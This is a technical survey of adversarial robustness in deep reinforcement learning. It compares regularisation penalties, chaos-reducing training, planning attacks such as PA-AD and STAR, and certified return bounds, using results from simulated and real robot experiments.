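### Errors that grow inside a world model

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond, and train their policy on its predictions. An encoder first compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers called the latent state. Any error in that list can grow as the model predicts further ahead. An error that grew by 5% per step would be more than eleven times as large after 50 steps.

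Fang, Du and colleagues (2025) penalised the Frobenius norm of the prediction model's Jacobian in *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models*. Unlike a policy penalty, this doesn't directly limit how much the encoder or the policy reacts to a changed pixel.

It still raised rewards on altered images. With strong Gaussian noise, the average reward of a simulated walker rose from 333 to 619. With images rotated by 30 degrees, the average reward of a four-legged robot rose from 389 to 611. Rewards on clean images were almost unchanged. These averages cover only five trials, and the main experiments included no attacker.

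Adding errors directly to the latent state during training tests the theory more clearly. With zero-mean errors, the walker's reward after 600,000 steps was 966 with the penalty and 43 without it. The penalty helped less consistently when the environment changed. With gravity reduced from 9.8 to 6, the walker did better with the penalty, but the four-legged robot scored 753 with it and 875 without it.

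### When lower sensitivity makes a policy worse

A robot closing a coffee machine should react when the machine moves but ignore a banana on the table. Shrinking the whole Jacobian weakens its response to both. In *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that this can also leave the robot reacting to the banana differently in similar situations.

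Suppose an action depends on the positions of the machine and the banana, and the Jacobian is (1, 0.5) at one state and (1, −0.5) at another. The same banana movement then pushes the action in opposite directions at the two states. Halving both Jacobians gives (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, −0.25), which weakens the useful reaction to the machine, and the banana still pushes the action in opposite directions. Changing both to (1, 0) removes the unwanted reaction to the banana and keeps the full reaction to the machine.

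The InneR method computes the matrix JᵀJ at each training state and averages it over a group of states where the policy responds to similar inputs. In the example, the average has 1 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A one-dimensional action needs only one direction of sensitivity, so InneR treats the smaller value as unwanted and penalises its share of the total, 0.25/1.25 = 20%. Halving both Jacobians doesn't change this share, but removing the banana's influence reduces it to zero. The penalty is also zero for Jacobians of (1, 0) and (3, 0), so the policy can still react to the machine more strongly in one state than another.

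This assumes that the policy already responds most to the useful directions. If it initially reacts more to the banana than to the machine, the penalty alone won't correct it, and the demonstrations have to show which object matters.

In a simulated navigation task, Christie and colleagues increased the number of state inputs from 8 to 32 by adding irrelevant ones. The final distance from the goal rose from 0.5 to 7.4 with ordinary imitation learning, but only from 0.2 to 0.9 with InneR. Penalties on the size of each Jacobian did worse than ordinary imitation learning throughout.

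They then tested the policies on a real robot arm in three tasks, with an apple, an orange and a banana as distractions. Average success was 56.7% with InneR and 18.3% with ordinary imitation learning. Without the fruit, the rates were 75.0% and 73.3%. On the coffee-machine task, a penalty on the sum of the Jacobian's singular values reduced the policy's response to the machine by 71% and to the fruit by 69%. InneR reduced the response to the machine by 6% and to the fruit by 19%.

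These results are good evidence against shrinking every response equally, but they don't rule out a weaker Jacobian penalty. In the navigation task, error rose steadily with the weight of the standard penalties, so a weight close to zero should have given an error close to that of ordinary imitation learning.

A small test with noisy object positions was less favourable to InneR. With 1 mm of added Gaussian noise, InneR succeeded in five of ten trials, compared with four for the standard Jacobian penalty and two for ordinary imitation learning. Both penalised policies failed when the noise reached 2 mm. In the navigation experiments, InneR took 5 to 6.5 times as long to train as an unpenalised policy.

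InneR would offer little protection against an attacker who can change the machine's reported position, because the policy is supposed to remain sensitive to that position. InneR could help if the attacker can change only irrelevant inputs, but Christie and colleagues didn't test either case.

### Most tests had no attacker

The table lists what each method penalises and, separately, the evidence that it works. A training state is a state where the method computes its penalty.

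| Method | What it penalises | Where | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MDP regulariser, including SA-DQN | Worst change in action probabilities, or loss of a Q-value lead | All observations within a budget around training states | Worst-case attacks, some adapted to each policy |
| SR²L | Worst change in the policy or Q-value | All observations within a budget around training states | Learning speed, random and adversarial disturbances |
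| Action-Jacobian penalty | Full Jacobian of the action | Training states | Smooth motion |
| L2C2-v2 | Difference in action probabilities | Random points near training states | Smooth motion, with Gaussian observation noise |
| RobustVLA | Log-probability gradient, up to a limit | Training states visited under noise | Image corruption and random action noise |
| World-model penalty | Jacobian of the prediction model | Training states in the latent space | Image corruption, changed gravity and latent errors |
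| InneR | Sensitivity outside a group's main shared directions | Groups of training states | Distractions, changed data and Gaussian noise |

None of the Jacobian-penalty experiments in this table measured resistance to a worst-case attacker. A2PD was tested only against attacks that followed its own gradients. The stronger evidence comes from penalties that cover the whole perturbation budget.

### Tuning robustness as a constraint

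A penalty with too small a weight leaves the policy fragile, but too large a weight may make it perform poorly even without an attack. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) adjust the weight during training.

They started with three existing methods. SA-Reg is the SA-MDP regulariser for policies that output action probabilities. Radial trains against a pessimistic version of the policy, in which good actions have the lowest probability any perturbation could give them and bad actions the highest. WocaR-RL estimates how much reward each action will bring under attack and favours the actions with the highest estimates.

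Andam and colleagues derived a new limit on how much return an attack can remove for each method. For Radial, the limit is

−E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + α · E[D(π, π′)]

where π′ is the policy under attack, γ is the discount factor for later rewards and A is an action's advantage over the policy's average action. The first average uses actions chosen under attack, but in states that the unattacked policy visits. The second term allows for the attack leading the agent into different states. It has the same form as SA-Reg, which helps explain why adding SA-Reg to Radial improves robustness. The limit for WocaR-RL contains a similar term.

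The new RaC methods use such limits as constraints. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial set a tolerated loss, such as 20% of the current return. They raise the penalty's weight when the calculated limit exceeds that loss and lower it otherwise. RaC-Mono instead requires the return under attack not to fall from one update to the next.

Andam and colleagues tested each finished policy by training separate attackers against it. They used 2,328 attacker settings for each combination of method and environment, while the earlier studies they cite used between 30 and 216. Some attackers used the robust Sarsa attack, and others used reinforcement learning to find the most damaging perturbations, including the attack from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021).

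The table gives the average return without an attack, then the lowest average return under any of the three kinds of attack. The ℓ∞ budgets for the simulated robots were 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
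| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Radial + SA-Reg | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Adding SA-Reg improved Radial and WocaR-RL in all three environments, sometimes by a large margin. An adaptive weight often helped further, but no RaC method was best in every environment. RaC-SA did slightly worse than SA-Reg in Hopper, and RaC-Mono did much worse than WocaR-RL with SA-Reg in Walker2d.

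The exact ranking is uncertain because returns varied widely. In Walker2d, the standard deviations for RaC-Radial under attack ranged from 1,333 to 2,002. The researchers also trained policies with many settings and reported the ones that performed best under attack, so a new training run would probably do worse.

The actual loss can exceed the tolerated loss. With a tolerance of 20%, RaC-Radial's return in Hopper fell by 43%. The implementation estimates some constants from recent experience and omits terms the mathematical limit needs to be valid, and training may not satisfy even this simplified constraint.

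The full limit would also be very strict. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, and a 20% tolerance, RaC-SA's limit could hold only if the attack changed the action probabilities by no more than 0.001 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy can lose far less reward than this limit allows for, so the tolerance is more useful as a training setting than as a prediction of lost reward.

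## Does a stable action at each step make a stable episode?

A stable action at each step doesn't guarantee a stable episode. Small changes in single actions can add up to a large loss of reward, and a policy that barely reacts to its input may fail to correct errors that a more reactive policy would. The damage also depends on the environment, which the policy's Jacobian doesn't describe.

### From changed actions to lost reward

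Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on how much expected return the strongest attack can take away:

largest loss ≤ α · max D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

The maximum is over every state s and every observation ŝ within the budget. D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. Moving 0.1 of probability from one action to another gives D = 0.1. The constant is α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max, where γ is the discount factor and R_max is the largest absolute reward.

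In the version that Qu and colleagues cite for A2PD, the constant is 19,802 when γ = 0.99 and the maximum reward is 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted return cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.005. Andam and colleagues' newer limits are similarly strict.

For a policy that always takes its top action, Qu and colleagues set D to 0 if the action stays the same and to 1 if it changes. If a perturbation can change the action in any state, even one the agent almost never visits, the bound rises from 0 to 19,802. The bound is the same whether the policy has one such state or thousands.

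The bound is large because it has to cover environments in which one wrong action can forfeit all later reward. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step for the right action, and an attacker moves 0.001 of probability to a wrong action at every step. If a wrong action forfeits only that step's reward, the agent loses 0.1 of the possible 100. If it forfeits all later reward, the agent loses 9.0. The bound is 19.8 in both environments, about 200 times the true loss in the first and twice the true loss in the second. Because the policy and the attack are the same in both, no measurement of the policy alone could distinguish the two cases.

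Zhang and colleagues also give an example with three states in which the policy that is best without an attack earns no reward under one, because the attacker can make each state look like one that calls for a different action. A policy that acts at random earns less without an attack, but an attack doesn't reduce its reward. They proved that the best policy under attack may have to be random, and that sometimes no single policy is best in every state.

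### When a less reactive policy does worse

Ignoring the observation is a poor choice when the agent has to keep a system steady. Suppose s is a robot's deviation from its intended position, and it changes at each step according to

s′ = As + Ba

where a is the action. The policy is linear, and the attacker adds δ to what it observes, so a = J(s + δ). Substituting this gives

s′ = (A + BJ)s + BJδ

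The policy's Jacobian J appears twice. It determines how strongly the attack enters the system, through BJ, and how much of the existing error remains after each step, through A + BJ. If |δ| is at most ε, each step adds at most |BJ|ε to the error and keeps a fraction |A + BJ| of the old one. When that fraction is below 1, the largest error the attacker can sustain is

|BJ|ε / (1 − |A + BJ|)

The table uses A = 1.1 and B = 1, so without any control the error grows by 10% per step.

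| J | Largest change in one action | Old error multiplied by | Largest sustained error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 0.2ε | 0.9 | 2ε |
| −0.6 | 0.6ε | 0.5 | 1.2ε |
| −1.1 | 1.1ε | 0 | 1.1ε |
| −1.6 | 1.6ε | −0.5 | 3.2ε |
| −2 | 2ε | −0.9 | 20ε |

Going from J = −0.6 to J = −0.2 cuts the attacker's effect on each action by two thirds but raises the sustained error from 1.2ε to 2ε. At J = 0 the attack has no effect, but the policy never corrects errors, so an initial error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 73 steps. A Jacobian penalty that pushed |J| below 0.1 would make this system unstable. Very large gains are also harmful because the policy overcorrects, so an intermediate gain is safest.

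The error also depends on whether the attacker's perturbation changes sign between steps. At J = −2, adding ε at every step sustains an error of 1.05ε, while alternating between +ε and −ε produces an error of 20ε. At J = −0.2, the constant attack produces the larger error, 2ε against about 0.1ε. For a given J, both attacks change each action by the same magnitude, so an attacker who only maximises that change has no reason to prefer one over the other.

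### Chaotic trajectories

For a real robot, A, B and J are matrices that change from state to state. The Lyapunov exponent summarises their combined effect over a long run. It is the average growth rate of a tiny error:

λ = (1/t) · ln(error after t steps / initial error)

in the limit of a very small initial error and a long run. This is still a first-order analysis, but of the policy and environment together. In the example above, λ is ln|A + BJ|, which is −0.69 at J = −0.6, −0.11 at J = −0.2 and +0.095 at J = 0. A system with many dimensions has one exponent for each, and the largest determines whether nearby trajectories separate. If that exponent is positive but the sum of all of them is negative, trajectories separate while staying within a limited region, and the system is chaotic.

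Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for trained policies on seven simulated control tasks. In one test, with a deterministic policy and simulator, they changed the torso angle of a walking figure by at most 0.0005 degrees at the start and made no further changes. The trajectories separated clearly after about 50 steps, and the total rewards differed substantially.

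The experiments used SAC and TD3, which are standard algorithms for continuous control, and Dreamer V3, which uses a world model. All three produced chaotic motion on the walking and running tasks. With a controller that took no action, the largest Lyapunov exponent was zero, so the chaos came from the trained policies acting on the system. On simpler tasks, such as moving a point or balancing a pole, SAC and TD3 brought nearby trajectories together. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic on these tasks, but its rewards still converged because the system kept moving within a region where the reward was high. Diverging states therefore don't always reduce the reward.

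As a remedy, Young and Pugeault add a penalty to Dreamer V3's policy training. The world model is stochastic, so it can predict different futures from the same starting state. The penalty is the variance among three of these predictions, so it pushes the policy towards actions whose consequences stay close together. They then tested the policies with Gaussian noise added to every observation.

In the table, the growth time is the number of steps an error would take to grow 10,000-fold at the measured rate. Each cell gives the value without the penalty, then with it.

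| Task | Reward | Largest exponent | Growth time | Better under noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 870 → 881 | 0.033 → −0.028 | 283 → never | Not reported |
| Cartpole balance | 979 → 971 | 0.025 → 0.023 | 370 → 399 | Yes |
| Cartpole swing-up | 781 → 866 | 0.015 → 0.024 | 618 → 392 | Yes |
| Walker stand | 973 → 962 | 0.169 → 0.065 | 55 → 141 | No |
| Walker walk | 949 → 951 | 0.161 → 0.141 | 57 → 66 | Yes |
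| Walker run | 646 → 698 | 0.135 → 0.111 | 68 → 83 | Yes |
| Cheetah run | 738 → 675 | 0.034 → 0.028 | 273 → 325 | No |

The penalty helped under noise in four of six tasks, but the exponents don't explain which ones. Among the tasks tested with noise, standing had by far the largest reduction in its exponent but no clear gain in reward, while swing-up gained reward although its exponent rose. The penalty may have helped in some other way, for example by making the policy less sensitive to noise at each step. Young and Pugeault present the method as a defence against attacks as well as noise, but didn't test it against an attacker.

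The walking policy also remained chaotic, and the penalty delayed the separation by only about nine steps in an episode of 1,000. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a related measure, the Lyapunov time 1/λ, which is how long an error takes to grow about 2.7-fold. For the walker, this time rose from 6.2 to 7.1 steps.

A later method had a much larger effect. Young and Pugeault (2026) argue in *GIFT* that chaos arises partly because the reward depends on only some of the state. The reward for a walking humanoid depends on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so it doesn't directly reward the policy for correcting small errors elsewhere. GIFT runs a trained policy from 128 starting positions and picks the run with the highest reward. It then continues training with a new reward for staying close to that run in every observed dimension.

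For SAC policies, this cut the largest exponent by a factor of 8 to 56. On the humanoid walking task, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.0034. That extends the growth time from 48 steps to about 2,700, which is longer than the episode. Reward stayed similar, at 940 compared with 920. The policy presumably has to react to more of its input to achieve this, although the paper reports no policy Jacobians.

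Results were weaker for PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The exponent fell by a factor of 3.2 at most and rose on one task. The PPO results also show that a low exponent doesn't guarantee good performance, since a humanoid that has fallen over and stays down is also very stable. Before fine-tuning, PPO's humanoid walking policy had an exponent of 0.012, far below SAC's 0.192, but it scored only 28 out of a possible 1,000.

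### Attacks that plan ahead

A small change to the agent's action can do more damage than a large one if the agent can recover from the large change but the small one leads it towards a state from which it can't. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call attacks that consider only the current step "myopic".

The PA-AD attack has two parts, a director and an actor. The director uses reinforcement learning to choose how the policy's behaviour should change at each step, and its reward is the reward the victim loses. The actor searches for a perturbation within the budget that pushes the policy as far as possible in that direction. If the victim always takes its top action, the director chooses the action the victim should take instead.

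This split makes the learning problem much smaller. An attacker that learns the perturbations directly must choose 28,224 numbers for every Atari frame, while the director chooses among at most 18 actions. Sun and colleagues proved that a perfect director and actor would form the strongest possible attack. In practice both are approximate, so the damage measured in experiments is only a lower bound on the worst case.

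The table compares PA-AD with two earlier attacks. MaxDiff is Zhang and colleagues' maximal action difference attack, and SA-RL learns the perturbations directly by reinforcement learning. SA-PPO is PPO with the SA-MDP regulariser. All budgets are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and the figures are average rewards.

| Victim and budget | No attack | MaxDiff | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong, 0.0002 | 21 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
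| DQN, Road Runner, 0.0005 | 46,278 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | −660 | −356 |
| PPO, Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO, Ant, 0.15 | 4,292 | 4,662 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

The last row matters most here, because SA-PPO withstood one attack but lost all its reward to another. Its training limits how much a perturbation can change the action probabilities, and it withstood MaxDiff, which is designed to maximise that change. The attack that succeeded selected which changes to make. Testing only with MaxDiff would have led to the conclusion that the policy was robust.

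The Atari rows are less clear evidence about planning. MaxDiff searches for the largest change in the whole probability distribution, but such a change affects a DQN agent's behavior only if it alters the top action. The search may also miss the largest change. The Pong perturbation budget is about a twentieth of one grey level, so rounding pixel values to whole grey levels would erase the perturbation. On HalfCheetah, where the observation has only 17 numbers, SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD.

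Training against PA-AD helped. On Ant, a PPO agent trained in alternation with the attacker averaged a reward of 2,986 under PA-AD. On Hopper, an agent trained the same way averaged 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL, so resistance to one planning attacker doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduces STAR, an attack that learns how to distribute its perturbation budget across the observation. The sign of a gradient still gives the direction of each perturbation, but a second network, trained to reduce the victim's long-term reward, sets how large the perturbation is in each coordinate.

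The paper illustrates the idea with a wheeled robot that has to avoid hazards on its way to a goal. When the attack spread its perturbations over all inputs, the robot wandered slightly but reached the goal. When the attack concentrated the same budget on inputs about what lay ahead, the robot hit hazards and never got there.

The main tests used two simulated four-legged robots.

| Attack | Aliengo, budget 0.025 | ANYmal, budget 0.1 |
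|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.5% of reward lost | 1.4% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 25.5% | 35.8% |
| Best earlier attack tested | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| STAR | 33.9% | 45.4% |

STAR put most of its perturbation on the body's orientation and the front legs, in a pattern that repeated over time, possibly in time with the robot's steps. STAR's lead over the other attacks is moderate, and each average covers 20 episodes. The comparison doesn't include any attack that plans ahead as PA-AD does.

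STAR's experiments support this better than its theory does. The paper derives conditions for a successful attack by taking each action's probability under attack, subtracting its original probability, and summing over all actions. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so this sum is always zero. The "necessary" condition therefore holds for every attack, and the "sufficient" one holds only if the attack changes nothing.

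### Guarantees for the whole episode

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* derives a certificate for the return of policies that learn by imitating recorded decisions. It limits the Lipschitz constant L of the whole policy by controlling the size of each layer's weights. An observation attack with budget ε can then reduce the expected return by at most

α · L · ε

For a policy that outputs action probabilities, α = R_max/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, this is 10,000, about half of the SA-MDP constant. The paper's policy for CartPole, a pole-balancing task, had a constant of 10 and was subject to perturbations of up to 0.1. With the same γ, the certified bound on the loss would be 10,000 × 10 × 0.1 = 10,000, again out of a possible 100. The bound would be informative only for perturbation budgets below 0.001.

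The paper also gives a version for policies that output a definite action, such as a motor command. This version measures how far the action moves instead of whether it changes, so it avoids the jump between 0 and 1. But it assumes that a small change in the state or action changes the distribution of next states only slightly, as measured by total variation distance. In a deterministic simulator, any two different next states are at the maximum distance of 1, however close they are. The certificate therefore doesn't cover ordinary deterministic simulations of walking robots, including three of the four tasks in the paper's experiments.

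The Lipschitz limit still helped in those experiments. The tests included an attacker trained to change the actions as much as possible and Zhang and colleagues' robust Sarsa attack. The table gives the average reward without noise, then the lowest average under any test. The budget was 0.1 for CartPole and 0.03 for the other tasks.

| Task | Ordinary imitation | With a Lipschitz limit |
|---|---|---|
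| Hopper | 3,340 / 889 | 3,330 / 1,094 |
| Walker2d | 4,378 / 1,394 | 4,370 / 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5,399 / 2,348 | 5,313 / 3,548 |
| CartPole | 483 / 186 | 473 / 207 |

The action-changing attack did the most damage on every task except CartPole. Unlike PA-AD, neither attack learns to plan against the victim, so the victim's worst-case return may be lower than these results show.

The paper notes that a policy with a large Lipschitz constant is not necessarily fragile, as Szegedy and colleagues had pointed out for classifiers. A very small constant doesn't prove that a policy is good either, because the certificate compares the policy's return under attack with its own return without one. A policy that ignores its input therefore gets a certificate of zero loss even if it always fails. In the paper's tests, setting the constant too low reduced reward even without noise.

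Other methods bound the return itself. *CROP* (2021) certifies the action at each state and the total reward separately, and describes certifying the reward as harder because the environment responds to the agent. Several of these methods add Gaussian noise to every observation, so that a sequence of observations with small adversarial perturbations looks much like one that could have occurred without an attack.

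*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes how Kumar, Levine and Feizi used this in 2021. Kumar and colleagues showed that, for the purpose of the bound, even an attacker who adapts during the episode is no stronger than one who uses the whole perturbation budget on a single coordinate at the first step. If the noise has standard deviation σ and 95% of unattacked episodes reach some reward, then at least 74% still reach it when the perturbations over the whole episode have a combined ℓ2 length of σ. At 2σ the guarantee falls to 36%.

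This guarantee needs no limit on the policy's Jacobian and no model of the environment. But it applies to the policy with the noise added, which may perform worse than the original. Its limit on the attacker's ℓ2 perturbation also covers the whole episode instead of each step. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.1 at each of 1,000 steps gives a total perturbation of 0.1 × √1000 ≈ 3.2, so σ would have to be about that large for the 74% guarantee to apply.

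Li and colleagues extended such certificates to an objective that penalises uncertain returns as well as low ones. When the risk parameter β is negative and close to zero, this objective is approximately the average return plus β/2 times the variance. Policies trained on it generally had higher certified returns than ordinary ones, especially at large budgets. Beyond a certain level of risk aversion, certified returns fell because the policies became too cautious.
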